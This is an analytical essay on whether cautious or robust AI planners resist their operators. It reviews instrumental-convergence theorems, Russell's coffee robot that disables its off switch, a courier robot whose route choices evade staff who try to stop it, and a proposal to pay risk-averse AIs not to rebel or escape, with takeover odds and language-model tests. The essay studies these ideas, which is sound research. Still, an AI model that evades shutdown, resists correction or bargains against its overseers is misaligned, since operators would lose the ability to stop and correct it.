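A robust planner also works backwards from its goal, but only through the states and actions in its model. A mail robot whose model has no actions for buying things or hiring people cannot plan to acquire wealth. It can still find a route or schedule that fewer events can disrupt, which is enough for implicit resistance.

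### How strong is the bias towards predictable outcomes?

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, uses decision theory to test how much anyone can predict about an agent whose desires are unknown. His agent, Sia, chooses between acts. The number $D(W)$ measures how well a possible world $W$ would satisfy her desires, and $P_A(W)$ is the probability of that world if she performs act $A$. She chooses the act with the highest expected utility,

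$$EU(A)=\sum_W P_A(W)\,D(W).$$

Gallow treats the values $D(W)$ as random draws. Every world has the same expected value, the probabilities are symmetric around it, and the draws for different worlds are independent. Under these assumptions, Sia is just as likely to prefer $A$ to $B$ as $B$ to $A$.

With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to come out on top. To show this, Gallow adds two assumptions. The draws follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every world, and no two acts can lead to the same world, because a full description of a world includes what Sia did. The standard deviation of $EU(A)$ is then

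$$\sigma\lVert P_A\rVert=\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

If an act is certain to lead to one world, $\lVert P_A\rVert$ is 1. If it leads to four worlds with equal probability, $\lVert P_A\rVert$ is 0.5, because good and bad outcomes partly cancel out in the average. The certain act is therefore more likely to have a very high or very low expected utility. A very high value leads Sia to choose the act, while a very low value hardly reduces its chance of being chosen, because Sia rejects any act that isn't the best. Gallow concludes that Sia is more likely to choose an act the less it leaves to chance.

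The effect is modest. Suppose Sia can choose between one act with a certain outcome and two acts that each lead to four equally likely worlds. Under Gallow's assumptions, she chooses the certain act with probability 0.40 and each of the others with probability 0.30. Adding more uncertainty to the alternatives cannot raise the certain act's probability above 0.5, because it has only an even chance of beating any one of them.

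Gallow's measure also differs from a planner's measure of risk. Suppose a mail route could end in a thousand slightly different ways, all of which take 13 minutes. In Gallow's sense this route leaves a great deal to chance, but it carries no risk for a planner that counts only minutes. The designers of a mail robot also know its goal, so they don't need to treat that goal as a random draw. Gallow's result therefore shows that an agent can lean slightly towards predictable outcomes without any aversion to risk, but it does not show that robust planners avoid their operators.

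In an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow doubts that this bias would lead Sia to eliminate humanity. Such a plan might leave a lot to chance, because its success could depend on how people responded. The same could be true of an open conflict between a machine and its operator. A detour through a tunnel is less likely to provoke a response, because the staff may not notice it or may think it is just a sensible route. If so, the unpredictability of people's responses is a stronger reason against explicit resistance than against implicit resistance.

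Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards acts that allow more choices later. The bias towards keeping desires could matter to an operator who wants to change a system's goal, though Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow gives an example in which the bias towards later choices works against survival. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so if Sia's desires are random and she commits to a plan in advance, she will probably play.

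A commenter on the draft described an agent that can improve its technology early to make its later actions more effective, and expected most random desires to favour doing so. Gallow replied that there may be more plans with such a first step, but that they may also leave somewhat more to chance, and he did not know which effect would be larger. The commenter objected that comparing two complete sequences of actions is the wrong test, because a random desire can be equally likely to favour either of any two sequences even when nearly all the best sequences begin with the same step. The bias towards predictable outcomes that Gallow describes is therefore an uncertain guide to long plans, in which an early step can change what is possible later.

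### Taking resources from a region the agent does not value

A plan can also affect people by using up something they need. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model a universe of separate regions. At each step, an agent distributes its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. Its total utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it values every state of that region equally.

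Their theorems concern a *cheap lunch*, a series of actions in a region that returns all the resources it uses and produces extra. For example, solar panels take energy to make but later produce more than that. Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region and can get a cheap lunch there using resources that its best plan leaves spare. Then at least one optimal plan takes the cheap lunch or gains resources from the region in some other way. If the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. The same holds for an agent that cares somewhat about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere outweighs the most it could lose there.

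Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it values. It can burn any bit, which permanently scrambles that bit and yields a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to turn a zero into a one. If there are enough zeros elsewhere, the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it is indifferent to.

In an office, this could happen with a wall socket. Suppose a courier robot charges its battery beside the staff desk. A few minutes of charging provide hours of work, so charging there is worthwhile. If the staff's stop transmitter needs the same socket, they can't use the transmitter while the robot charges. This can happen even if the planner's model includes only the socket and the battery.

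In the socket example, the courier's model has no variable for the transmitter. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems does model the region it strips, including its states and how they change, but places no value on them. The result is similar because neither agent's objective counts the loss.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent always finds the best plan, which no real system can do. They also model the agent as separate from its environment, so they can represent its survival only crudely.

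Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that results like these fall well short of a case for catastrophe. He separates the claim that some things would help many agents reach their goals from the stronger claim that many agents will pursue those things, and from the even stronger claim that they will do so enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

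Thorstad objects to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument by pointing out that designers set the weight of each region in the bit universe. If they gave the human region a large weight, the agent would move resources into it. He also suggests that designers could limit the agent's utility, make it risk-averse, or tell it to ignore any act that people would probably judge catastrophic.

The claim about robust planners is much more modest than the one Thorstad attacks. The courier needs only a detour to avoid its operators, and it takes the detour because its designers asked for reliability. Thorstad's proposal to give people more weight would help only if the model had a variable to apply that weight to. Risk aversion is also a doubtful remedy, because an aversion to long delays sends the courier into the tunnel.

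But Thorstad also asks whether simple technical fixes would remove the threat, which is a fair challenge to the courier example. The building-wide radio switch is one such fix, so the case for implicit resistance is weakest where operators can easily add an independent channel.

### A coffee robot and its off switch

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public debate from 2019 in which several AI researchers argued about whether machines would resist being switched off. The debate began with an article in which Yann LeCun of Facebook and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote that intelligence alone does not produce a drive to dominate.

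The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a toy Markov decision process. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the human would switch the robot off with probability $p$, the robot succeeds with probability $1-p$ when it leaves her alone and with probability 1 when it presses the button. The optimal policy is to press the button, however small $p$ is. Russell stressed that the robot needs no hatred or built-in survival instinct to do this.

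The result assumes that pressing the button has no downside. If pressing it reduced the payoff by a fraction $c$ of the coffee's value, it would be worthwhile only when $p$ was greater than $c$. Zador raised an objection of this kind when he said that people would retaliate against a robot that killed them. He added that an all-powerful robot could protect itself in other ways, such as with a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that researchers also wanted to avoid a robot that nobody could switch off.

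LeCun made five points in reply:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to stay on.
- Designers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an objective with no safeguards.
- They would have to be incompetent not to include a way to add new safeguards later.
- Even a very intelligent machine would remain vulnerable to physical attack.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power.

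LeCun compared Russell's worry to worrying about cars without brakes. Russell replied that companies already use bad objectives, citing Facebook's past practice of maximising clicks. LeCun saw the same case as normal error correction, since Facebook had changed the objective when problems appeared. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner thinks both sides missed the central question of how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given a particular environment and their beliefs about the agent's objective.

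Russell's robot resists explicitly, because its model includes the human and what she might do. The resistance becomes implicit if we replace the human with an unexplained fault that switches the robot off with probability $p$, and the button with a cover that protects the switch from bumps. By the same arithmetic, the optimal policy is to fit the cover. The cover also keeps a person's hand off the switch, although the model contains no person.

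With this change, LeCun's penalty for disabling a human would not prevent the robot from fitting the cover, because no variable records that anyone has lost access to the switch. He is still right that the robot has no reason to stay on after the delivery, but that does not help an operator who wanted to prevent the delivery. Brakes would still work if designers put them outside the planner's control, for example in a second switch that the cover does not reach.

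### Dangerous plans and the rules that select them

In 2023, Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, made the more sweeping claim that carrying out a random plan for an extremely ambitious technical goal, such as running a copy of a human brain at high speed on a computer, would very probably kill everyone. By a random plan, he means one drawn, weighted by length, from all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve the goal. He attributes the danger to the task itself, because he thinks the great majority of these plans are dangerous, whatever kind of mind produced them.

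Turner objects that a claim about most successful plans presupposes a rule for choosing among them. Drawing at random by length is one such rule, and a real AI might use another. He contrasts a pure-success rule, which takes the plan most likely to succeed, with a rule that considers only safe plans. In symbols, the two rules are

$$\text{pure success: } \arg\max_{p}\Pr(\text{success}\mid p),\qquad \text{safe success: } \arg\max_{p\,\in\,\text{Safe}}\Pr(\text{success}\mid p).$$

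Turner calls the difference between their chances of success the *alignment tax*. Its size depends on the world, but the selection rule determines whether the planner will accept a lower chance of success to use a safe plan. If no safe plan can succeed, any attempt at the task is dangerous, but if safe plans work just as well as the others, the danger comes entirely from the rule. Turner accepts as a reasonable conjecture that strong optimisation for success would select dangerous plans by default, partly because there are so many of them.

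A commenter replied that the rule can matter in principle without mattering much in practice. When someone closes a sliding door between two containers of gas, neither side will hold more than 55% of the particles, almost certainly, because very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. A device that moved the door rapidly to let particles through in only one direction could produce such an arrangement, but this possibility doesn't undermine the ordinary explanation. Dangerous plans could be common enough for the same kind of explanation to work, though the commenter took no firm position on whether they are.

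A robust planner that maximises its chance of success follows a rule close to pure success. With an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, the rule is

$$\arg\max_p\,\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\Pr_P(\text{success}\mid p).$$

The planner's objective contains no term for whether anyone can stop the plan, so if the most reliable plan is also the hardest to stop, the planner selects it. For the courier, limiting the choice to routes where staff can step in would lower the chance of arrival within 15 minutes from 1.00 to 0.90. This drop of ten percentage points is an alignment tax, and the planner will apply the limit only if the designer requires it.

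Bensinger's claim about most plans doesn't carry over to this planner. The planner takes the best plan instead of drawing a successful one at random, and it searches only the plans that its model can express. Even if nine of a building's ten reliable routes bypassed the staff, the best route could be the tenth. A planner with a chance constraint is even further from selecting for success alone. Among the plans that meet the required probability, it picks the one that uses the fewest resources, which operators may well be able to stop.

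Turner's safe rule is hard to apply to a planner with no variable for operators, because its model can't distinguish the plans that operators can stop from those they can't. Designers could make the distinction themselves, for example by deleting the tunnel from the courier's map. The planner would then send the robot past the desk without representing anyone there. But designers would have to know in advance which routes, speeds and backup robots would prevent staff from stepping in. To work that out, they would need a description of the staff, including where they work, how long they take to notice a problem and how their commands reach the robot.

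## The opposing view: a planner cannot aim at what its model leaves out

The missing variable that makes Turner's safe rule hard to apply also limits what a planner can do against its operators. Two plans that differ only in whether staff can stop the robot get the same score, so the planner cannot search for the one that makes the robot harder to stop.

A planner whose model had a state called "held by staff" could find that closing the tunnel door behind the robot keeps people out, or that a metal sheet over the receiver blocks the radio. The courier's planner has no such state in its model, so it would close the door only if this saved time or prevented a fault. The metal sheet does neither, so the planner has no reason to use it.

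As long as its model stays fixed, the courier's planner also can't respond when the staff change tactics. If they notice that the robot always takes the tunnel and post someone at the exit, the model still gives the tunnel a delay probability of zero, so the robot keeps using it and the staff can stop it on every trip. The planner obstructs them only where faults and stops occur in the same place, and people can remove that overlap. If someone cleared away the carts and left the staff's stops out of the log, the model would show the desk route taking 10 minutes with no delays, and the robot would return to it.

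To do more than the courier, a planner would need what Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls *strategic awareness*. A planner has it if its models can represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. Such a planner could work out what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a person could. The courier's model cannot represent that question. Carlsmith adds that strategic awareness comes in degrees. A warehouse robot that models people as moving obstacles represents more than the courier does, but it does not represent their authority.

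### Incentives in a causal diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the idea that a planner aims at some variables and not others. It represents a decision problem as a *causal influence diagram*, in which nodes are variables and arrows show which ones directly affect others. One node is the decision, one or more are utilities, and the rest are ordinary features of the world.

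An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if influencing $X$ is a means to more utility. To test for this, Everitt and colleagues imagine that the agent's decision could affect $X$ separately from everything else. Let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would take under decision $d$, and let $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ be the total utility if $X$ took that value while the agent otherwise followed its optimal policy $\pi^*$. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

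$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,\big]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,\big],$$

where $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes before it decides. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility. If there is no such path, the incentive is impossible. If there is one, the incentive is possible but depends on the numbers.

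The courier's diagram has a decision, "route", and a utility, "travel time". An arrow runs from route to travel time, because the routes differ in length. Another runs from route to "delay", and a third from delay to travel time. Arrows also run to delay from two other nodes, "carts" and "staff want to inspect the robot". No arrow runs from route to either node, since the robot's choice of route does not change what the staff want.

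A path therefore runs from the route through delay to travel time. A planner that minimises expected time takes the desk route, which averages 12 minutes. If it could keep that route but have the tunnel's zero delay, the trip would take 10 minutes, so it has an incentive to control delay. No path runs from the route through the staff's wishes, so the planner has no incentive to control those.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish this from *value of control*, which a variable has if the agent would gain from being able to set it. The staff's wishes have value of control, because the robot would arrive sooner on average if nobody ever wanted to inspect it. But none of the robot's actions can change those wishes.

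The result depends on which variables appear in the diagram. Suppose someone adds a node for "staff stop the robot on this trip" without changing the robot or the building. The diagram now has a path from the route through the stop to travel time, because staff can stop the robot only at the desk and a stop delays it. Without stops, the desk route would average 11.4 minutes instead of 12, so the new diagram shows an incentive to control them.

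Everitt and colleagues require the diagram to show the full causal structure of the environment, which favours the version with the extra node. But in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) draw the structure that a learning algorithm optimises, which they note may differ from the true one. When a planner searches its own model, the diagram of that model is the right guide to what the planner aims at, although the fuller diagram better shows what happens to the staff.

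### Removing the stop from the model on purpose

A designer can also leave the stop out deliberately. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes this for hypothetical future machines that match or exceed people at general problem solving. His agent plans in a model that is wrong on purpose about what the stop button does. At each step it works as follows:

1. The agent adds its latest observation to a record of states, actions and the states that followed.
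2. A learning system uses the record to predict the next state from the present state and action.
3. The agent's computer uses these predictions to build a *planning world*, which starts from the present state. People in this world can press the stop button, but pressing it does not halt the agent.
4. The computer finds the policy $\pi_p^*$ with the highest expected reward in the planning world.
5. The agent takes the action that this policy recommends, unless it is in stop mode, in which case it does nothing.

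With $o$ for the record, $s$ for the state and $m$ for the mode, the agent's actual policy is

$$\pi(o,s,m)=\begin{cases}\pi_p^*(s) & \text{if } m=\text{go},\\ \text{do nothing} & \text{if } m=\text{stop}.\end{cases}$$

The mode switches permanently to "stop" when someone presses the real button, when a time limit passes, or when the expected reward in the planning world rises above a set maximum, which would suggest a sudden growth in the agent's power. Pressing the button doesn't change what the agent can do in the planning world, so the agent gains nothing directly by preventing a press.

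Holtman considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see that the button is an obstacle to its reward and remove it. He thinks this confuses two agents. Only the agent in the planning world has the reward function, and in that world the button isn't an obstacle to anything.

The design does not remove what Holtman calls indirect incentives. An agent rewarded for making paperclips might plan to threaten people into helping it, and the threats might work better if it first blocked access to the button. The agent could also damage a safety device for unrelated reasons. In a related design, people correct the reward function through a terminal. The agent is indifferent to the signal from the terminal but could still use the terminal as scrap metal for paperclips. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper metal nearby. He accepts that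 errors in the learned model could also lead to damage, and that no technique reduces these risks to zero.

When someone halts Holtman's agent, the record shows that the agent took the action "do nothing", which gives the learning system no grounds for attributing the halt to the place where it happened. The courier's log instead records a stop as a delay on the desk route. Merely omitting operators from the courier's model is therefore weaker than Holtman's method, although Holtman does not discuss robust planning or draw this comparison.

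### What a safety check needs the model to contain

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) gives the world model a different role. It proposes that AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which would be based on a world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The model need not be complete, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

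The specification for the courier robot might require only that the robot never hits anyone. The model would then have to include people's positions but not their authority. If the specification required that staff could stop the robot within a minute on any trip, the model would also have to include the staff and how they communicate with the robot. A proof that the robot avoids collisions would not show that anyone could stop it.

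A limited model therefore prevents the planner from searching for ways around the staff, but it also prevents a verifier that uses the same model from noticing that the staff have lost access. Designers could give the planner a narrow model and the verifier a broader one, but the broader one may be hard to build. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable models of how AI systems affect their environment as a research goal and describes them as still challenging to construct.

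*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which could serve as a guardrail for AI agents. It is meant to be safe because it lacks agency, so its model would not have to leave out operators. Such a system could hold the broader model and check the courier's plans for their effect on the staff.

### Effects without an incentive

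The main reply to the opposing view is that a planner can affect something it has no incentive to affect. Everitt and colleagues say explicitly that their definitions of incentives do not cover side effects. Every optimal policy might change a variable in the same way even if that variable has no influence on utility. The courier's detour, for example, takes the robot out of the staff's reach whether or not being out of reach saves any time.

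Armstrong and Gorman (2021) make this point against the causal-diagram account in *Counterfactual control incentives*. They argue that an agent may systematically influence a variable that carries information about its utility, as if it were trying to, even when the diagram shows no control incentive. The carts near the courier's desk carry this kind of information about the staff, so avoiding the carts means avoiding the staff.

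In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) ask when it is enough to remove an incentive. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. They want an agent that does not use beliefs as a means to its ends, instead of trying to reward the right beliefs.

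Their method, a *path-specific objective*, gives the agent credit only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. In one test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent evaluates each plan as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

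Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives careless handling. In their second test, a simulated recommender system chose articles for users whose tastes shifted towards the articles they were shown. The path-specific objective slowed the shift with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some shift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive does not guarantee safety, and they regard proving stability as an open problem.

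The courier example can show what Holtman's method and the path-specific method would each change. Neither was designed for CVaR, so this extends both. Holtman's method would leave the staff's stops out of the desk route's delays. The path-specific method would treat the stops as delicate and assume the same 3% rate of stops on either route, so that the robot gets no credit for avoiding them. The table gives the CVaR over the worst fifth of trips for two buildings, one with few faults on the desk route and one with many.

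| Treatment of the staff's stops | 2% faults, 3% stops | 7% faults, 3% stops |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as delays at the desk | Desk 15, tunnel 13: tunnel | Desk 20, tunnel 13: tunnel |
| Left out of the model | Desk 12, tunnel 13: desk | Desk 17, tunnel 13: tunnel |
| Assumed equal on both routes | Desk 15, tunnel 16: desk | Desk 20, tunnel 16: tunnel |

Both methods bring the robot back to the desk in the building with few faults, but neither does so in the building with many. The staff's access to the robot is not stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, because a planner that aims only to avoid carts can still remove that access. A radio receiver would be closer to the puzzle box if it worked everywhere and no fault gave the planner a reason to disable it.

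The path-specific method also needs a variable for the stops, which the courier's model lacks, so that it can hold them fixed.

### Repeated delays and a planner that updates its model

Many planners update their models from experience, whereas the claim that a planner cannot respond to new tactics assumed a fixed model. Suppose the courier can also cross a courtyard, which takes 15 minutes and has a 20-minute delay on one trip in a hundred. The planner still has no variable for staff, but after every hundred trips it re-estimates the delay probability of the route it has just used. With delays of this length, each percentage point of delay probability adds one minute to a route's CVaR over the worst fifth of trips.

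The staff now try to regain access by following the robot. Wherever they meet it, they stop it on 5% of trips.

| Trips so far | Where the staff have been | Desk | Tunnel | Courtyard | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Desk | 20 | 13 | 16 | Tunnel |
| 100 | Tunnel exit | 20 | 18 | 16 | Courtyard |
| 200 | Courtyard gate | 20 | 18 | 21 | Tunnel |
| 300 | Courtyard gate | 20 | 13 | 21 | Tunnel |

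When the staff move to the tunnel exit, the robot moves to the courtyard. When they follow it there, it goes back to the tunnel. To someone watching, the robot seems to be evading them. If the robot's model had been fixed, one person at the tunnel exit would have been enough to stop it.

Caution makes the robot abandon the tunnel at a lower rate of stops. Under CVaR, four stops in a hundred trips are enough to make the tunnel worse than the courtyard, compared with twelve if the planner considered only average times.

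*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test for whether such behaviour is directed at the staff. It proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe fails this test because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. A thermostat alone also fails, but a thermostat considered together with its designers passes, since they would have built it differently for a different heater. By the same reasoning, the courier adapts to the staff only if its updates are counted as part of the system, because its model is otherwise fixed.

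Kenton and colleagues use this test to criticise the causal-diagram account. Everitt and colleagues had suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward. But if engineers fit that model to data from users who have already seen recommendations, a change in how people react will change the predictions, which will then change the recommendations. The original diagram does not show this connection. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentives read from a diagram are reliable only if the rules connecting its variables do not depend on one another. The courier's updates create a similar connection, because the staff's behaviour changes the log, which changes the route.

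The robot's resistance is still implicit, since its planner would respond the same way to carts that happened to appear wherever it went. It also lacks foresight. A planner that represented the staff could infer that they can stand in only one place at a time, and could change route before they arrived. The courier's planner changes route only after a hundred trips' worth of delays, which the staff can exploit. After trip 300, they could return to the tunnel exit and stop the robot on eight of the next hundred trips. The tunnel's CVaR would rise to 21 minutes, the same as the courtyard's, and the planner would send the robot back past the desk.

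A designer who wanted better predictions might narrow this gap without meaning to. Suppose the robot gets a camera, and its learning system detects that an orange patch near the tunnel exit often precedes a delay. The staff wear orange vests. The planner now makes the robot wait until the patch is gone. If the robot would also wait for an orange traffic cone, the model's variable for the patch represents only a sign of delay. If the system learns to distinguish vests from cones, because only the vests follow the robot around, the model has begun to represent the operators, even though nobody labeled the variable that way.

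A theoretical result suggests that demands for better performance push in this direction. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if its losses, meaning the gaps between its results and the best possible ones, stay small across a large enough range of changes in that environment. When the tunnel was always clear, a robot that always took it was at most three minutes slower on average than the best choice, and needed no causal model. Once staff can stand at the tunnel exit and stop the robot on every trip, the same habit can make it 23 minutes slower, since the tunnel then takes 33 minutes and a clear desk route takes 10. To keep its losses small wherever the staff go, the planner would need to learn what makes the delays shift between routes.

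*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine their models as they act, while also building a symbolic version that people can analyse formally. A year after launch, such an agent's planner may use different variables from the ones an engineer approved. If the symbolic version were updated along with the model, she could check each update for a variable that tracks the orange vests before the planner used it to choose a route.

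## The view that risk aversion makes a planner yield

In the examples so far, caution has usually made the courier harder to stop. But there is also a good argument that caution makes a planner more likely to yield. Defying an operator is dangerous, and a planner that gives extra weight to bad outcomes has more reason than most to avoid a conflict it might lose.

### Paying a cautious AI not to rebel

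In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report for the research organisation Forethought, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill make this argument about future AI systems that know they could rebel. They imagine an AI that has an unintended goal, such as making paperclips. Its developers would modify it or shut it down if they found out, so it has little to lose by trying to escape their control. Thornley and MacAskill propose paying the AI so that it has something to lose, and training it beforehand so that a small payment is enough.

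The training would make the AI risk-averse in resources, meaning things like money and computing power that help with almost any goal. The target is the utility function

$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w},$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and $\alpha$ sets how risk-averse it is. With $\alpha=0.01$, a wealth of $100 has a utility of 0.63 and $400 has a utility of 0.98. The whole universe is worth no more than 1. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), because the agent's attitude to a given gamble doesn't change as it grows richer.

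Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it the $x$ dollars they promised. Rebellion is then worth at most 0.5, and the AI cooperates if

$$0.51\,(1-e^{-0.01x})>0.5,\quad\text{that is,}\quad x>100\ln 51\approx 393.$$

The risk-averse AI would yield for $394, while a risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would demand 98% of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future income at 10% a year.

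More generally, let $p$ be the probability of payment and $q$ the probability that a rebellion succeeds. However large the prize, the AI cooperates if

$$x>\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{p-q}.$$

With $p=0.9$ and $q=0.5$, the price falls to $81. The price rises without limit as $q$ approaches $p$, and once $q$ reaches $p$, no payment can match a large enough prize. Thornley and MacAskill accept that their scheme would not deter an AI that was nearly certain to win. They hope to make deals with earlier, weaker systems and use those systems' safety research to align later ones.

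Too much risk aversion makes an AI even less likely to attempt a takeover, but it can also make the AI steal small amounts. Suppose the AI can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. At $\alpha=0.01$ it cooperates, because the expected utility is 0.09 for stealing and 0.50 for cooperating. If $\alpha$ is above about 0.07, it steals the $10.

### Objections to the bargain

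Some critics think the scheme would only postpone a rebellion. A cautious AI could take the money until its chances improved, whereas a risk-neutral one might try early, fail and give everyone a clear warning. Thornley answers that waiting for such a warning means accepting a real chance that the attempt succeeds. He would rather pay the AI to reveal its goals. For example, someone could give it money, tell it to donate the money to a certain charity, and see whether it spends the money on something else.

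Another objection is that, from the AI's point of view, developers are a permanent source of risk, because they make mistakes, change their policies and could cut off its pay. This risk builds up every day, while an escape carries a single risk of detection, so at some point a cautious AI might prefer to escape.

Thornley replies that an AI with $\alpha=0.01$ cares very little about anything beyond its next $400. At $10 a day, it earns that in 40 days. The developers are unlikely to make a disastrous mistake in that time, while a failed escape would cost the AI the money. This reply depends on the wage, since at 10 cents a day the same $400 would take 11 years to earn, leaving far more time for such a mistake. Thornley and MacAskill do recommend paying well above the minimum, partly to allow for errors in their estimates.

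They also consider whether an AI might take over because people are unpredictable. If the AI cooperates, the number of future paperclips depends on human decisions, and a successful takeover removes that uncertainty. In their example, where a successful rebellion yields 1,000 paperclips, the price of cooperation without this uncertainty is enough money for 392.95 paperclips. However large the uncertainty, the price is at most 393.18, because a failed rebellion leaves the AI just as exposed to human decisions as before.

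Their answer about catastrophes is similar. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a disaster that a successful takeover would prevent, while payment would only let the AI soften it. If the AI rebels, the takeover fails half the time, which leaves a 10% chance of an unsoftened disaster. If it cooperates, the chance of disaster stays at 20%, but the AI has a 51% chance of being paid, so the chance of an unsoftened disaster is 9.8%. A CARA agent cares mostly about avoiding an unsoftened disaster, so it cooperates.

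Thornley and MacAskill concede that a risk-averse AI with strong views about the state of the world might disobey an instruction that it thought would make a catastrophe more likely. If it is 90% sure that it could still receive and spend its pay during the catastrophe, it will tolerate an instruction that makes the catastrophe about ten times as likely. To tolerate a thousandfold increase, it would have to be 99.9% sure. They therefore advise companies not to combine CARA with a goal such as maximising welfare without constraints. They don't apply this argument to commands to stop, but obeying such a command could also make a catastrophe more likely. An AI that manages the cooling of a chemical plant might judge that its own shutdown would make an unlikely explosion a thousand times as likely, and its caution would then be a reason to keep running.

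### Small bets and enormous ones

The bargain depends on a disposition that developers can't test directly, because they can't safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world. They can only train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over to large ones.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, investigated how far risk aversion generalizes in language models. They mainly tested Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. In training, it chose between gambles with prizes of up to $100. In the hardest tests, some hypothetical prizes exceeded $10^{77}$ dollars, which stood for a correspondingly vast quantity of resources. Each question offered one option with a good chance of a moderate prize, which the researchers counted as "cooperate", and another with a smaller chance of a much larger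 prize, which they counted as "rebel".

| Training method | What it involves | "Cooperate" choices at the highest stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | | about 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Worked examples of cautious answers | 70% |
| Tie training | The same, with some questions whose best options are exactly tied | 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | 52% |
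| Activation steering | A fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity during use | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from two other families. They call the results encouraging but conclude that the models' caution is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe, since even the best-trained models still took the "rebel" option about a third of the time. The prizes in the questions are also hypothetical, and a model may act differently when it has a real opportunity.

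The models may have partly learned the format of the questions. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared these older methods with one that describes a cautious character in ordinary language and trains the model to act as though that description were always present. They used two Qwen models and two of Google's Gemma models, and varied the form of the test, for example by hiding the choice inside a larger task. On the Qwen models, the best character-trained versions chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the older methods. On the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. When the test no longer included a menu of options, models trained by the older methods often fell back on their training template and put the whole budget into the gamble.

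Dhoot and colleagues also measured side effects, including changes in "survival instinct", using a standard set of questions that test whether a model expresses a wish to avoid being shut down. The scores rose for some models and fell for others. If caution about money generally made a model more willing to be switched off, the scores should have fallen for all of them. The only large side effect common to all four models was a stronger preference for immediate rewards.

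Some models become more cautious at higher stakes without this training. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a gamble's average value to avoid the risk at the lowest stakes, and roughly 15% at $10 million. They are still much less risk-averse than the proposed target. With a 15% discount, a model would sell a coin flip that pays $10 million or nothing for $4.25 million, while a CARA agent with $\alpha=0.01$ would sell it for $70.

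### Handing over when the model may be wrong

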